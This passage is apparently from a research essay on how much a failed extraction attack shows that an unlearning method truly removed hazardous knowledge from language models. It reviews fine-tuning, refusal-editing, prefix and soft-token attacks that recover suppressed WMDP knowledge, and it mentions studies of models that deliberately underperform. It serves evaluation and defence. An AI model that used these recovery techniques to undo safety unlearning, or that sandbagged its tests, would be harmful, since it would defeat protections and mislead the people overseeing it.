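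None of these changes raises the estimate above 14%, and a tester who ignores the data reaches only 18%. The more serious limitation is that every model came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues note that other models may behave differently, and recalculating from the same eight rows cannot correct for that.

### Models that never enter the count

The same calculation makes a failed tampering attack look like much stronger evidence. Tampering attacks succeeded on all seven models known to have the knowledge, so the probability of a failure on the next such model is 1/9 and *L* is 9. One failed round of tampering would then raise the probability that a model lacks the knowledge from 10% to 50%.

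That reasoning is circular, because the seven models count as having the knowledge only because tampering succeeded on them. Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors confirm a disease mainly in patients who tested positive, most of the cases the test missed are never confirmed, so the test seems to miss very few. Similarly, if every attack fails on a model that still has the knowledge, testers can't tell it from a model that has lost it. They leave it out when they estimate *d*, and the estimate comes out too high.

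Suppose 100 unlearned models still have the knowledge. No known attack recovers it from 30 of them. One attack recovers it from 63 of the other 70, and other attacks recover it from the remaining seven. The testers know of only 70 models with the knowledge, so they calculate a *d* of 63/70, or 0.9, which gives an *L* of 10. The true *d* is 0.63 and the true *L* is 2.7. If the prior probability that the knowledge is absent is 10%, a failed attack should raise it to 23%, but the testers will calculate 53%.

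In Che and colleagues' table, TAR is the model that may be missing from the count. If it has the knowledge too, tampering succeeded on seven models out of eight. The probability of another failure is then 2/10, *L* is 5 instead of 9, and the posterior falls from 50% to 36%. One model makes that much difference because there are so few.

The input-space estimate is less circular, because a different kind of attack identified the seven models. Any remaining bias probably runs in the same direction, so 1.13 is, if anything, too high. If fine-tuning fails to recover knowledge that a model has, prompts are unlikely to recover it either, so counting such models would lower the estimated *d* for prompts further.

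The positive control that Kaur calls for, an attack on a model known to have the knowledge, avoids this problem if testers build the knowledge in. A password-locked model, for instance, answers well only when the prompt contains a password, so a tester with the password can confirm the knowledge is there without an attack. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, warns that knowledge may be easier to extract from password-locked models than from models that underperform because of goals they developed in training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that if extraction from a test model is trivial, a successful attack shows only that the model was weakly protected.

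Few groups have enough test models to support a large *L*. If an attack succeeds on all *n* of them, the uniform starting assumption gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it fails on the next one, so *L* is *n* + 2. Ten successes out of ten would give an *L* of 12 and raise a 10% prior to 57%. Raising that prior to 95% would take an *L* of 171, which requires 169 successes without a failure. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had ten test models and concluded that detection rates couldn't be estimated at all.

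### When the answer comes out in the wrong form

Some failures come from the way testers score the answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested the same eight unlearning methods with reworded prompts. It counted an answer as properly formatted only if the model's next token was exactly A, B, C or D, and gave every other answer the score for guessing, 25%. A version of the Zephyr-7B model treated with RMU used the right format only 40% of the time. About 40% of its properly formatted answers were correct, and its overall score was about 30%.

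This scoring could hide much of what a model knows. A model that had lost no knowledge and still answered at Zephyr's original accuracy of 66.5%, but used the right format only 40% of the time, would score 0.4 × 66.5% + 0.6 × 25%, or about 42%. That is below the halfway point between guessing and the original model's accuracy, which is about 46%, so the attack would count as a failure by the standard used for Che and colleagues' table.

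To account for this, Jang and colleagues also checked which of the four letters the model rated most probable, whatever it wrote. The two measures mostly agreed, and the researchers concluded that unlearned models generally don't hide knowledge through formatting. But letter probabilities can also miss knowledge. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined an early TAR model that scored about 25% on the biology questions when they compared the probabilities of the four letters. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, it wrote free-form answers that often didn't begin with a letter. Human readers and GPT-4o worked out which option each answer chose, and accuracy was more than 45%. After finding biology texts among the material this model was supposed to retain, the TAR team released a second version,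 which showed no such jump.

### Models too damaged to answer

When Qi and colleagues asked the second TAR model harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with nonsense. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model. A model in this state will fail questions about dangerous biology whether or not its weights encode the answers, so *L* is close to 1.

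GradDiff shows that a damaged model can still have the knowledge. In Che and colleagues' table, its written answers score 0.13, almost as low as TAR's 0.12, and it did no better than guessing on the biology questions before tampering. Tampering raised its biology score to 0.67, close to the original model's. TAR's failure to get past 0.36 is therefore weak evidence that its knowledge is gone, because the attacks may not have repaired the model enough for it to answer.

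A simple control is to ask the model harmless questions from a neighboring field before and after the attack. If it can't answer those, its failure to answer the target questions is only weak evidence that it lacks the target knowledge. Jang and colleagues ran a similar check with a short test of general knowledge and found lower scores for TAR, GradDiff, RepNoise and RMU+LAT. They acknowledge that these models may resist prompting partly because they have lost some general ability.

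They nonetheless describe RMU and TAR as achieving robust removal. The case for RMU looked good because rewording the questions barely changed the model's accuracy, classifiers trained on its internal states found nothing useful, and its general knowledge was intact. Yet tampering raised the RMU model's score in Che and colleagues' table from 0.26 to 0.57. The two teams studied RMU on different base models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but this is the kind of result one would expect with an *L* of 1.13. Prompts fail on most unlearned models that still have the knowledge, so their failure on RMU was only weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

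Jang and colleagues did find one prompt attack that worked, which brought an ELM model to 57.3% by adding irrelevant text in another language. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best of five input-space attacks left ELM at 0.38. If Jang and colleagues' attack also worked on that ELM model, input-space attacks would have one success in seven instead of none, *L* would be 1.29, and a 10% prior would rise to 12.5%. A stronger set of prompts makes later failures slightly more informative, but still far from conclusive.

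### Checking that the attack itself worked

An attack can also fail because the tester set it up badly. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how an attack's success rate depends on the number of settings the attacker tries. Their attack edits the part of a model that produces refusals. They counted it as a success when the model complied with a harmful request, which isn't the same as testing whether the model has a piece of knowledge. Against one defended model, a single setting picked at random succeeded on 4% of requests, twenty settings on 39%, and all 96 on 73%. If these were detection probabilities, *L* for a failure would range from 1.04 to 3.7, even though a report might describe all three as the same attack.

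Testers should confirm that an attack did its immediate job before they interpret its failure. Suppose a tester suspects that unlearning only taught a model to refuse questions about the target, and edits the model to stop it refusing. The tester should first try the edited model on other requests that it used to refuse. If it still refuses them, the edit didn't work, and the failed extraction isn't evidence that the knowledge is missing. The tester can't run this check on a model that hardly refused anything before the edit. If the refusals stop and the knowledge still doesn't appear, refusal probably wasn't what hid it.

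Even then, the failure is evidence only against one form of suppression. Suppose the tester thinks that refusals account for 20% of the ways a model could hide this knowledge, and that a working edit would recover it in 95% of those cases and in none of the others. The detection probability is then 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so *L* is 1.23, and a 10% prior probability of absence rises to 12%. Without the check, the tester would also have to allow for the chance that the edit did nothing, which would bring *L* even closer to 1.

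Outside auditors may have a harder time choosing good settings than the developer. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tends to need fewer examples to recover knowledge when they match the format of the unlearning data. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer did the unlearning may pick the wrong format. *d* is then lower for the same budget, so a failure should count for less.

### Defenses trained against the attack

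Developers can lower *d* on purpose by training the model to withstand a particular attack. TAR, for example, simulates a fine-tuning attack at each training step and then adjusts the weights so that the attack does less damage. The model may become harder to fine-tune in the ways that were simulated while its weights still encode the knowledge.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to remain robust under the tests it considered. The paper used 28 test attacks, some running for as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 applied the same approach to the same collection of biology texts with different settings, so the tests were less varied than their number suggests. The headline result was an average over all 28, but two attacks largely broke the defense using LoRA, a less compute-intensive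 form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Those two successes are much stronger evidence about whether the knowledge is present than the average is.

Qi and colleagues then repeated three of the original attacks on the second TAR model, running each five times and changing only the random seed. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and one had reached about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, the best result for each attack passed 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The original figures fell within the range of the new runs, so nobody had misreported them. Results varied greatly from run to run, which could not be seen from a single run.

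They also traced the frequent failures to the first few steps of fine-tuning, which changed a TAR model's weights enormously and seem to have wrecked the model before it could recover anything. When they made the start of training more stable, the attack worked consistently. Fine-tuning only on the texts that TAR was designed to retain also recovered most of the accuracy, which suggests that the knowledge had been in the weights all along.

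RepNoise had a similar history. Its original test code presented the fine-tuning data in a fixed order, so rerunning the attack would have reproduced the same failure. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data, the best of five runs did about as much damage as on an undefended model at two of the learning rates they tried. They measured compliance with harmful requests rather than accuracy on a knowledge test.

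Under the earlier calculation for tampering, a tester who estimated *d* from the other seven methods would have given TAR's resistance an *L* of 9 and raised a 10% prior to 50%. But none of those methods includes training against a fine-tuning attacker, so the tester could learn little from them about how often fine-tuning fails on a model that has had such training. Che and colleagues mostly trained their own TAR models and used far fewer fine-tuning steps than Qi and colleagues, so nobody has shown that the particular model in the table still had the knowledge. The released TAR model very probably did, however, so it is hard to treat the table's one resistant model as a case of removal.

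Later work has tested more defenses with more varied attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 models and tuned the attack settings for each pairing of attack and model. The defenses it tested largely failed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 steps of fine-tuning defeated both its new unlearning method and the older methods tested alongside it.

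Protection against one attack also carries over poorly to others. Kuo and colleagues compared five defenses against fine-tuning, and TAR did best, cutting the success rate of fine-tuning attacks by 26 percentage points. All five remained vulnerable to the refusal-editing attack, which involves no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only with harmful fine-tuning is incomplete because someone running their own copy of a model can change its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires.

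Some researchers now state the limits of a failed attack more carefully. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tests whether a defense still works after someone fine-tunes the model on harmless economics material and then attacks it. After ten passes through the attack data, the attack's score was 5.1% with the defense and 6.5% without it. The paper claims this result only for that harmless task and attack budget, not for an attacker who retrains the model from scratch with unlimited computing power.

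## What if the attack itself supplies the missing knowledge?

A model that lacks a fact can still produce it under attack. It may guess correctly, fine-tuning may teach it the fact, or an optimized prompt may encode the answer. These are false recoveries, with probability *f*. A model may also work the fact out from other things it knows, and whether that counts as false depends on what the tester wants to find out.

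The table shows how *f* affects both outcomes of an attack with *d* = 0.9 when the prior probability of absence is 10%. All values are illustrative.

| *f* | Weight of a failure, for absence | Weight of a success, for presence | Probability of absence after a failure | Probability of absence after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | unlimited | 52.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.8 | 35.7% | 5.8% |
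| 0.85 | 1.5 | 1.06 | 14.3% | 9.5% |

When *f* rises from 0 to 0.5, a success goes from proof that the model has the knowledge to weak evidence that it does. A failure also loses half its weight, because half of the models that lack the knowledge now appear to have it. The last row uses the success rates of Kaur's weaker procedure, for which either result provides little evidence.

Guessing is the easiest source of false recoveries to calculate. A model that knows nothing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time. If a tester asks one such question ten times and counts any right answer as a recovery, then *f* is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, assuming the guesses are independent. Guessing matters much less on a long test. With 157 questions, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points around a mean of 25%, so it would practically never reach 47.5%.

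### Fine-tuning that teaches

Fine-tuning a model on some questions can raise its score on others, even when it could not have known any of the answers beforehand. Feng and colleagues found this using TOFU, a benchmark of questions on 200 fictitious authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU was written. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although the researchers expected that learning facts about one person would not help it answer questions about another.

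They attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the questions. For example, if the right option tended to be the longest, a model could learn to pick long options without learning anything about the authors. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

This doesn't mean that earlier fine-tuning attacks mostly produced false recoveries. Feng and colleagues themselves cite a result by Łucki and colleagues. A model treated with RMU scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions, and fine-tuning it on five examples of material it was supposed to retain raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five examples could teach the model the test format or some quirk of the questions, but they are very unlikely to teach it that much biology.

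The amount of training therefore helps to distinguish recovery from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to specify the right answer given the model's predictions. They add up these losses and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost after training. Writing ℓᵢ for the loss on example *i*, *n* for the number of examples and ℓ_test for the average loss of the trained model on new examples,

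excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × ℓ_test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning on 100 four-option questions lowers a model's loss from 2 bits, the value for guessing, to 0.2 bits. If the loss drops abruptly after five examples, the model has absorbed 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits, which looks more like recovery. If it falls steadily over all 100, the total is about 90 bits, which looks more like teaching.

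Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with proofs and toy models, so it isn't yet a tested way to audit unlearning. A low total can also occur because one example reveals a rule that answers many questions, or because learning the answer format produces a rapid early improvement. Accuracy before fine-tuning doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it can be the same whether the ability is hidden or absent.

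### Prompts that carry the answers

A prompt can supply information even when no human reader would recognize it. Łucki and colleagues used a search algorithm to find a 100-token prefix that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculated that a prefix of this length could hold that many correct answers. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so giving the right answer to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the prefix about 1,500 bits.

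The prefix would need even less room than this, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. Supplying the answers to 40% of the questions and guessing the rest would give a score of 55% and take about 1,040 bits. But the prefix may not have contained the answers, even if it had room for them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so information about the others would have had to come from a model. It could have come from the unlearned model, in which case the knowledge was still there, or from the original model, because the search favored prefixes that made the unlearned model's internal state resemble the original's. Feng and colleagues conclude only that the source is unclear.

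They then tried to inject answers on purpose. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology test until it overfitted, and used seven of the questions to optimize a prefix on that copy. Adding the prefix to the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

This shows that a prefix can produce a large rise in a model that has not undergone unlearning. It is weaker evidence that the prefix supplied the answers, since the ordinary model had presumably been trained on some biology and may have known more than its score of 39.9% suggests. A useful control would be to optimize a prefix in the same way on the ordinary model. If that prefix produced the same rise, the overfitted copy would not be the source.

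The answer format is another reason for doubt. In a separate test of a prefix attack on an unlearned model, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote out. The prefix may have helped the model choose letters without restoring the facts. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add.

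Soft tokens are an extreme case. A soft token is a list of numbers that an attacker can set freely and feed to the model in place of a token from its vocabulary. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimized soft tokens separately for each question until the model produced a given answer. They tried this on models that had never trained on TOFU, models fine-tuned on it, and fine-tuned models that had then undergone one of seven unlearning methods.

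| Model | Soft tokens needed, Llama 2 | Soft tokens needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, range over seven methods | 3.06–3.40 | 3.11–3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. With a longer search, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer. The attack succeeds whether or not the model has the knowledge, so *d* and *f* are both close to 1 and a success has a weight of about 1. The number of tokens needed is also nearly the same in both cases, so counting them doesn't help.

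Chen and colleagues also made the models produce strings of random characters, which almost certainly never appeared in the training data. One soft token was enough to produce a string of 150 characters, and ten tokens were enough for more than 400. Each character came from a set of 94, so a 150-character string contains about 980 bits, all of which the attacker supplied.

The result applies to attacks optimized separately for each known answer, which Che and colleagues' rules excluded. A soft prompt optimized on some questions and tested on unrelated ones would also avoid the main problem.

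### Working the answer out again

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could rediscover 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning. They applied unlearning to three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, one algorithm at a time. They then gave each model programming problems with a time limit chosen to require the unlearned algorithm. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt it received feedback on what had gone wrong. They ran 128 trials for each algorithm at each of three hint levels.

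Without hints, the three models recovered 11 of the algorithms between them, and none recovered the other nine. The recovered algorithms tended to be simpler. One Qwen model found a sufficiently fast solution in 55.5% of trials for Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm but in none for Strassen's matrix multiplication method.

In some of these recoveries, the models may have recalled the algorithm rather than reinvented it. When Zhao and colleagues asked the same Qwen model about Huffman coding, a data compression method, 98.3% of its responses revealed nothing about the algorithm. Yet the model solved 93.8% of the programming problems that called for Huffman coding. The unlearning had trained it to give readable answers to conceptual questions without disclosing the algorithm, and the training data deliberately excluded the programming problems. This could easily have suppressed explanations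 while leaving the model able to write the code. Zhao and colleagues warn that unlearning may not have removed the knowledge, and they treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on how well the models can invent algorithms.

Step-by-step hints raised average recovery to between 47% and 73%, depending on the model. With these hints, a success mainly shows that the model can turn a description into code. One unlearned Qwen model solved 37.5% of the problems on reversing the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a way of rearranging text. The original model solved 0.8% with the same hints. The unlearned model can hardly have retained more of the original's knowledge than the original had, so retained knowledge can't fully explain its score.

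Under the working definition, an unaided derivation is a genuine recovery, but a success that depends on hints containing most of the answer is a false recovery. Checking whether unlearning removed the algorithm itself is harder for a developer, because a model that succeeds unaided could have either recalled the algorithm or derived it.

### Testing on facts the attacker never saw

In 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed a fine-tuning attack designed to avoid teaching the model the answers being tested. A tester splits facts that cannot be inferred from one another into two groups, *T* and *V*. The developer applies unlearning to both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the model on *T* and asks about *V*. If unlearning trained the model to withhold such facts in general, fine-tuning on *T* may reverse this and make *V* accessible again. It shouldn't teach *V*, because the facts in *T* don't imply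 those in *V*.

Deeb and Roger applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods and four sets of questions: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, WMDP with overlapping questions removed, and randomly generated birthdays. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, fine-tuned on four and tested on the fifth. For academic knowledge, *T* and *V* covered different subjects.

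They reported a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. The rate is

accuracy on *V* of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on *T* / accuracy on *V* of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

This isn't the share of facts recovered, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions. A recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 36.6 points out of 45, or 81%. A model that knew nothing and guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 36%. (The 70% is invented.)

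Two further experiments come close to measuring *f* and *d* directly. To check whether the attack teaches the facts, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on *V* across many settings was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. To check whether the attack detects facts that remain, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until its accuracy reached 98%. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts remained in the first. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and fine-tuning on *T* brought it back to 92%.

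The gap between 92% and 31.2% is good evidence that the attack distinguishes hidden birthdays from absent ones, although it comes from very few models. Deeb and Roger used only the birthdays to check whether the attack teaches the missing facts. The same check would be hard to run on the years of famous events, because any capable model already knows many of them. The check matters because questions can share patterns even when their facts are unrelated, as Feng and colleagues found with Phi-1.5.

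Deeb and Roger expect their method to miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because revealing one would not help reveal the others. Both the method and their definition of removal suit distinct facts better than skills such as coding.

Later researchers also tested on held-out facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), an attack that received part of the unlearned material recovered little beyond that part, so including the supplied facts in the score would have overstated the recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's attack and argues for comparing final accuracy on the held-out facts. The gain from fine-tuning can mislead when models start from different scores. For example, a hypothetical model that rises from 25% to 50% gains more than one that rises from 40% to 55%, but ends with lower accuracy.

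Another option is to deliberately teach the answers to both the unlearned model and a model that never had them, then compare their gains. For real knowledge, the second model has to be pretrained on filtered data, which is expensive, but the comparison is cheap with invented facts. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) divides the gain of the model that never saw the facts by the gain of the unlearned model, and caps the ratio at 1. If the unlearned model's score rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the other model's from 0.2 to 0.3, again with invented scores, the ratio is 0.2. Teaching alone should produce similar gains in both models, so a low ratio suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports ratios of only 0.06 to 0.20 for scores based on the overlap between the model's wording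 and the reference answer.

### Why the score matters more than pass or fail

When an attack can slightly improve a model that lacks the knowledge, the exact score is more informative than whether it passed a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that after an attack, models with the knowledge average 0.60 accuracy and models without it average 0.35. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold for success is 0.475, halfway between the averages.

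A model scores 0.45. If the tester reports only that it scored "below 0.475", the calculation uses the probability of any score in that range. It is 0.9938 if the knowledge is absent and 0.0062 if it is present, so *L* is about 160. But 0.45 is two standard deviations above the average for absence and three below the average for presence. The heights of the two curves at that point give

*L* = e^(−2²/2) / e^(−3²/2) = e^2.5 ≈ 12.

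With a 10% prior, the pass/fail report would raise the probability of absence to 95%, while the actual score raises it to only 58%. With these distributions, *L* for a score of *x* is e^(100(0.475 − *x*)), so *L* falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each percentage point the score rises.

| Score after the attack | *L* from the actual score | *L* from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | about 268,000 | 160 |
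| 0.45 | 12 | 160 |
| 0.47 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The pass/fail report treats nearly equivalent scores of 0.47 and 0.48 as strong evidence for opposite conclusions. It also gives a near miss the same weight as a complete failure.

The 268,000 in the first row isn't believable, because it assumes that the attack always affects a model that has the knowledge. If the attack doesn't affect 5% of such models, and they score like models that lack the knowledge, then *L* can't exceed 20 however low the score, and for a score of 0.45 it falls from 12 to about 8. A tester who uses the actual score therefore needs a realistic estimate of how scores vary, especially at the extremes.

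Real scores overlap much more than these. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a small Llama model with facts about fictitious authors and 30 without them, then compared 12 ways of scoring the models. For each scoring method, they calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses the same design for models that handle both images and text.

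The next table gives an approximate *L* for each AUC, assuming that both groups follow normal distributions of equal width and that the threshold lies halfway between their averages. The last AUC comes from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, whose method copies internal activations from one run of a model into another.

| Way of scoring | AUC | Approximate *L* for a score below the threshold |
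|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Word overlap after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 3 |
| Relative probability of right and wrong answers | 0.95 | 7 |
| Activation patching | 0.971 | 10 |

Word overlap does poorly partly because a model can match the wording of an answer without knowing the fact in it. Even the best of these four would raise a 10% prior to only about 53% if the tester reported just pass or fail. The values of *L* may also be too high for unlearned models, because Dorna and colleagues' 30 models with the knowledge had trained on it and had not undergone unlearning. Their scores measure how well a test detects knowledge that nobody has tried to hide.

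## What prior probability of absence should an unlearned model get?

A failed attack multiplies the odds that the knowledge is gone, so the result depends on the odds the tester starts from. One way to choose the starting odds is to use a base rate, the share of models treated with a similar method that turned out to have lost the knowledge.

### Counting earlier cases

On the evidence so far, a model unlearned with any of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested should get no prior probability of absence. Tampering brought the knowledge back in models from seven of the methods, and Qi and colleagues recovered most of it from the released model of the eighth, TAR.

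A record of none in eight doesn't make the rate zero. Under the same uniform starting assumption as for *d*, the probability of success in the next case after *k* successes in *n* cases is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Zero successes in eight gives 1/10, or 10%. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. It suits a tester who thinks that methods of a given kind either nearly always work or nearly always fail. With this prior, the formula becomes (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1), so zero in eight gives 0.5/9, or about 5.6%.

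Both formulas assume that the cases are independent, but these eight are not. The models share a base model and a subject, and four of the methods (RMU, RMU+LAT, RepNoise and RR) work in much the same way. Once RMU had failed, a tester could have guessed that RMU+LAT would fail too, so the second failure added little evidence. Nobody knows how many independent cases the eight are equivalent to, but the table shows how much the result depends on that number.

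| Independent cases, all failures | Probability of absence, uniform | Probability of absence, Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 20% | 12.5% |

A more awkward problem is that testers can prove that knowledge is present but not that it is absent, so every settled case is a failure of unlearning, apart from models that never saw the material. A record of only settled cases would show no successes even if half of all unlearning worked. "None in eight" is informative because it covers every method in the experiment. If two more methods had withstood every attack, the record would be eight failures and two unknowns. The uniform formula would then give from 1/12, if neither had removed the knowledge, to 3/12, if both had.

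### Methods that change outputs or steer representations

Attacks published in 2024 showed how shallow the leading methods were. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared three treated versions of Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before treatment. One version was treated with RMU, another with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to treat the target answers as bad examples, and the third only with ordinary safety training, which taught it to refuse such questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

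| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples of the target material | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples of retained material | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The five examples behind the 62.4% came from the material the model was supposed to forget. The 61.6% is better evidence of suppression because the ten examples behind it came from material the model was supposed to keep, so they are very unlikely to have taught it the answers. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. RMU was also easier to reverse than refusal training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge.

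Training a model's outputs can leave knowledge in place even when the outputs match the target almost exactly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's predictions in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster than the oracle did. The same happened with multiplication and division. The faster relearning shows that the first model kept something useful from its original training, though not necessarily the whole skill.

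Researchers have a rough idea of what goes wrong with RMU and similar methods, which push the model's internal state for target text toward a chosen vector, usually a random one. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as flooding the model with noise that obscures its access to the knowledge. It reports that pushing toward a direction associated with truthful answers instead cut Zephyr's score on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 28.2%, nearly as far as a random vector did, and made the model more truthful on a separate test. If almost any large push works, the method is probably moving the model away from the knowledge rather than erasing it.

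Newer methods have mostly not done better. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested six methods on three models using three attacks, none of which involved fine-tuning. One attack sampled answers at random instead of taking the most probable one, another repeated key words from the question, and the third quantized the model. The table gives the highest recovery rate that any attack achieved on direct questions, as a percentage of those that unlearning had made the model fail.

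| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 85.7 | 79.7 | 95.0 |
| NPO | 82.3 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| Task vector subtraction | 39.0 | 66.4 | 56.8 |
| RMU | 73.5 | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| Attention shifting | 78.9 | 96.0 | 90.8 |
| PALU | 4.0 | 51.8 | 30.3 |

The one clear exception is PALU, which makes the model uncertain about the first words of its answer. On Llama it resisted all three attacks but halved the model's score on a set of reasoning tasks, and on Qwen3-14B more than half the knowledge came back. Attention shifting on Qwen3-32B could easily have passed for a success, because quantization and repeated key words recovered nothing on direct questions, but random sampling recovered 90.8%.

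Some of these rates are less reliable than they look. Attention shifting had lowered Llama's accuracy on direct questions by only 5.8%, so the recovery rate in that case is based on few questions. Random sampling can also produce right answers by luck. A recovery rate of 35% doesn't show whether the model still has the other 65% of the facts.

Four of the six methods were not in Che and colleagues' experiment. Counting them as failures too gives no successes in twelve, and a probability of 7% with the uniform formula or 4% with Jeffreys'. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* covers the literature up to mid-2026 and concludes that none of the three families of gradient-based methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. That agrees with the count but shouldn't be added to it, because a survey reports many of the same experiments. Its standard for true forgetting is also stricter than the absence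 of a particular fact, because it requires a model equivalent to one retrained without the data.

### A method that has held up so far

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) makes the best case for an exception. A model's internal states vary mostly along a few dominant directions. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the states along those directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when calculating what to change. It works best on top of MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the MLP layers, and CIR, which filters widely shared directions out of the weight updates.

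The next table gives accuracy on held-out questions after Deeb and Roger's attack. Guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | Biology after attack | Cybersecurity after attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model, not attacked) | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| RMU | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 29.7 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 31.4 | 28.5 |
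| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 26.4 | 31.6 |

SAM, an older technique meant to make unlearning hold up when the weights change slightly, did better than MCU on cybersecurity. The gradient ascent model ended up scoring higher than the original on biology, probably because fine-tuning on similar questions helps a little by itself.

The researchers also tried an attack aimed at their own method, fine-tuning the model to reproduce the original model's internal states. The MCU model reached only 28.0% on biology and 28.7% on cybersecurity, while a model treated with gradient ascent returned to 64.7% and 58.6%. MCU has held up much better than RMU, but the researchers had not yet tried jailbreaks or quantization. The held-out sets were also small, with about 29 questions on biology and 41 on cybersecurity.

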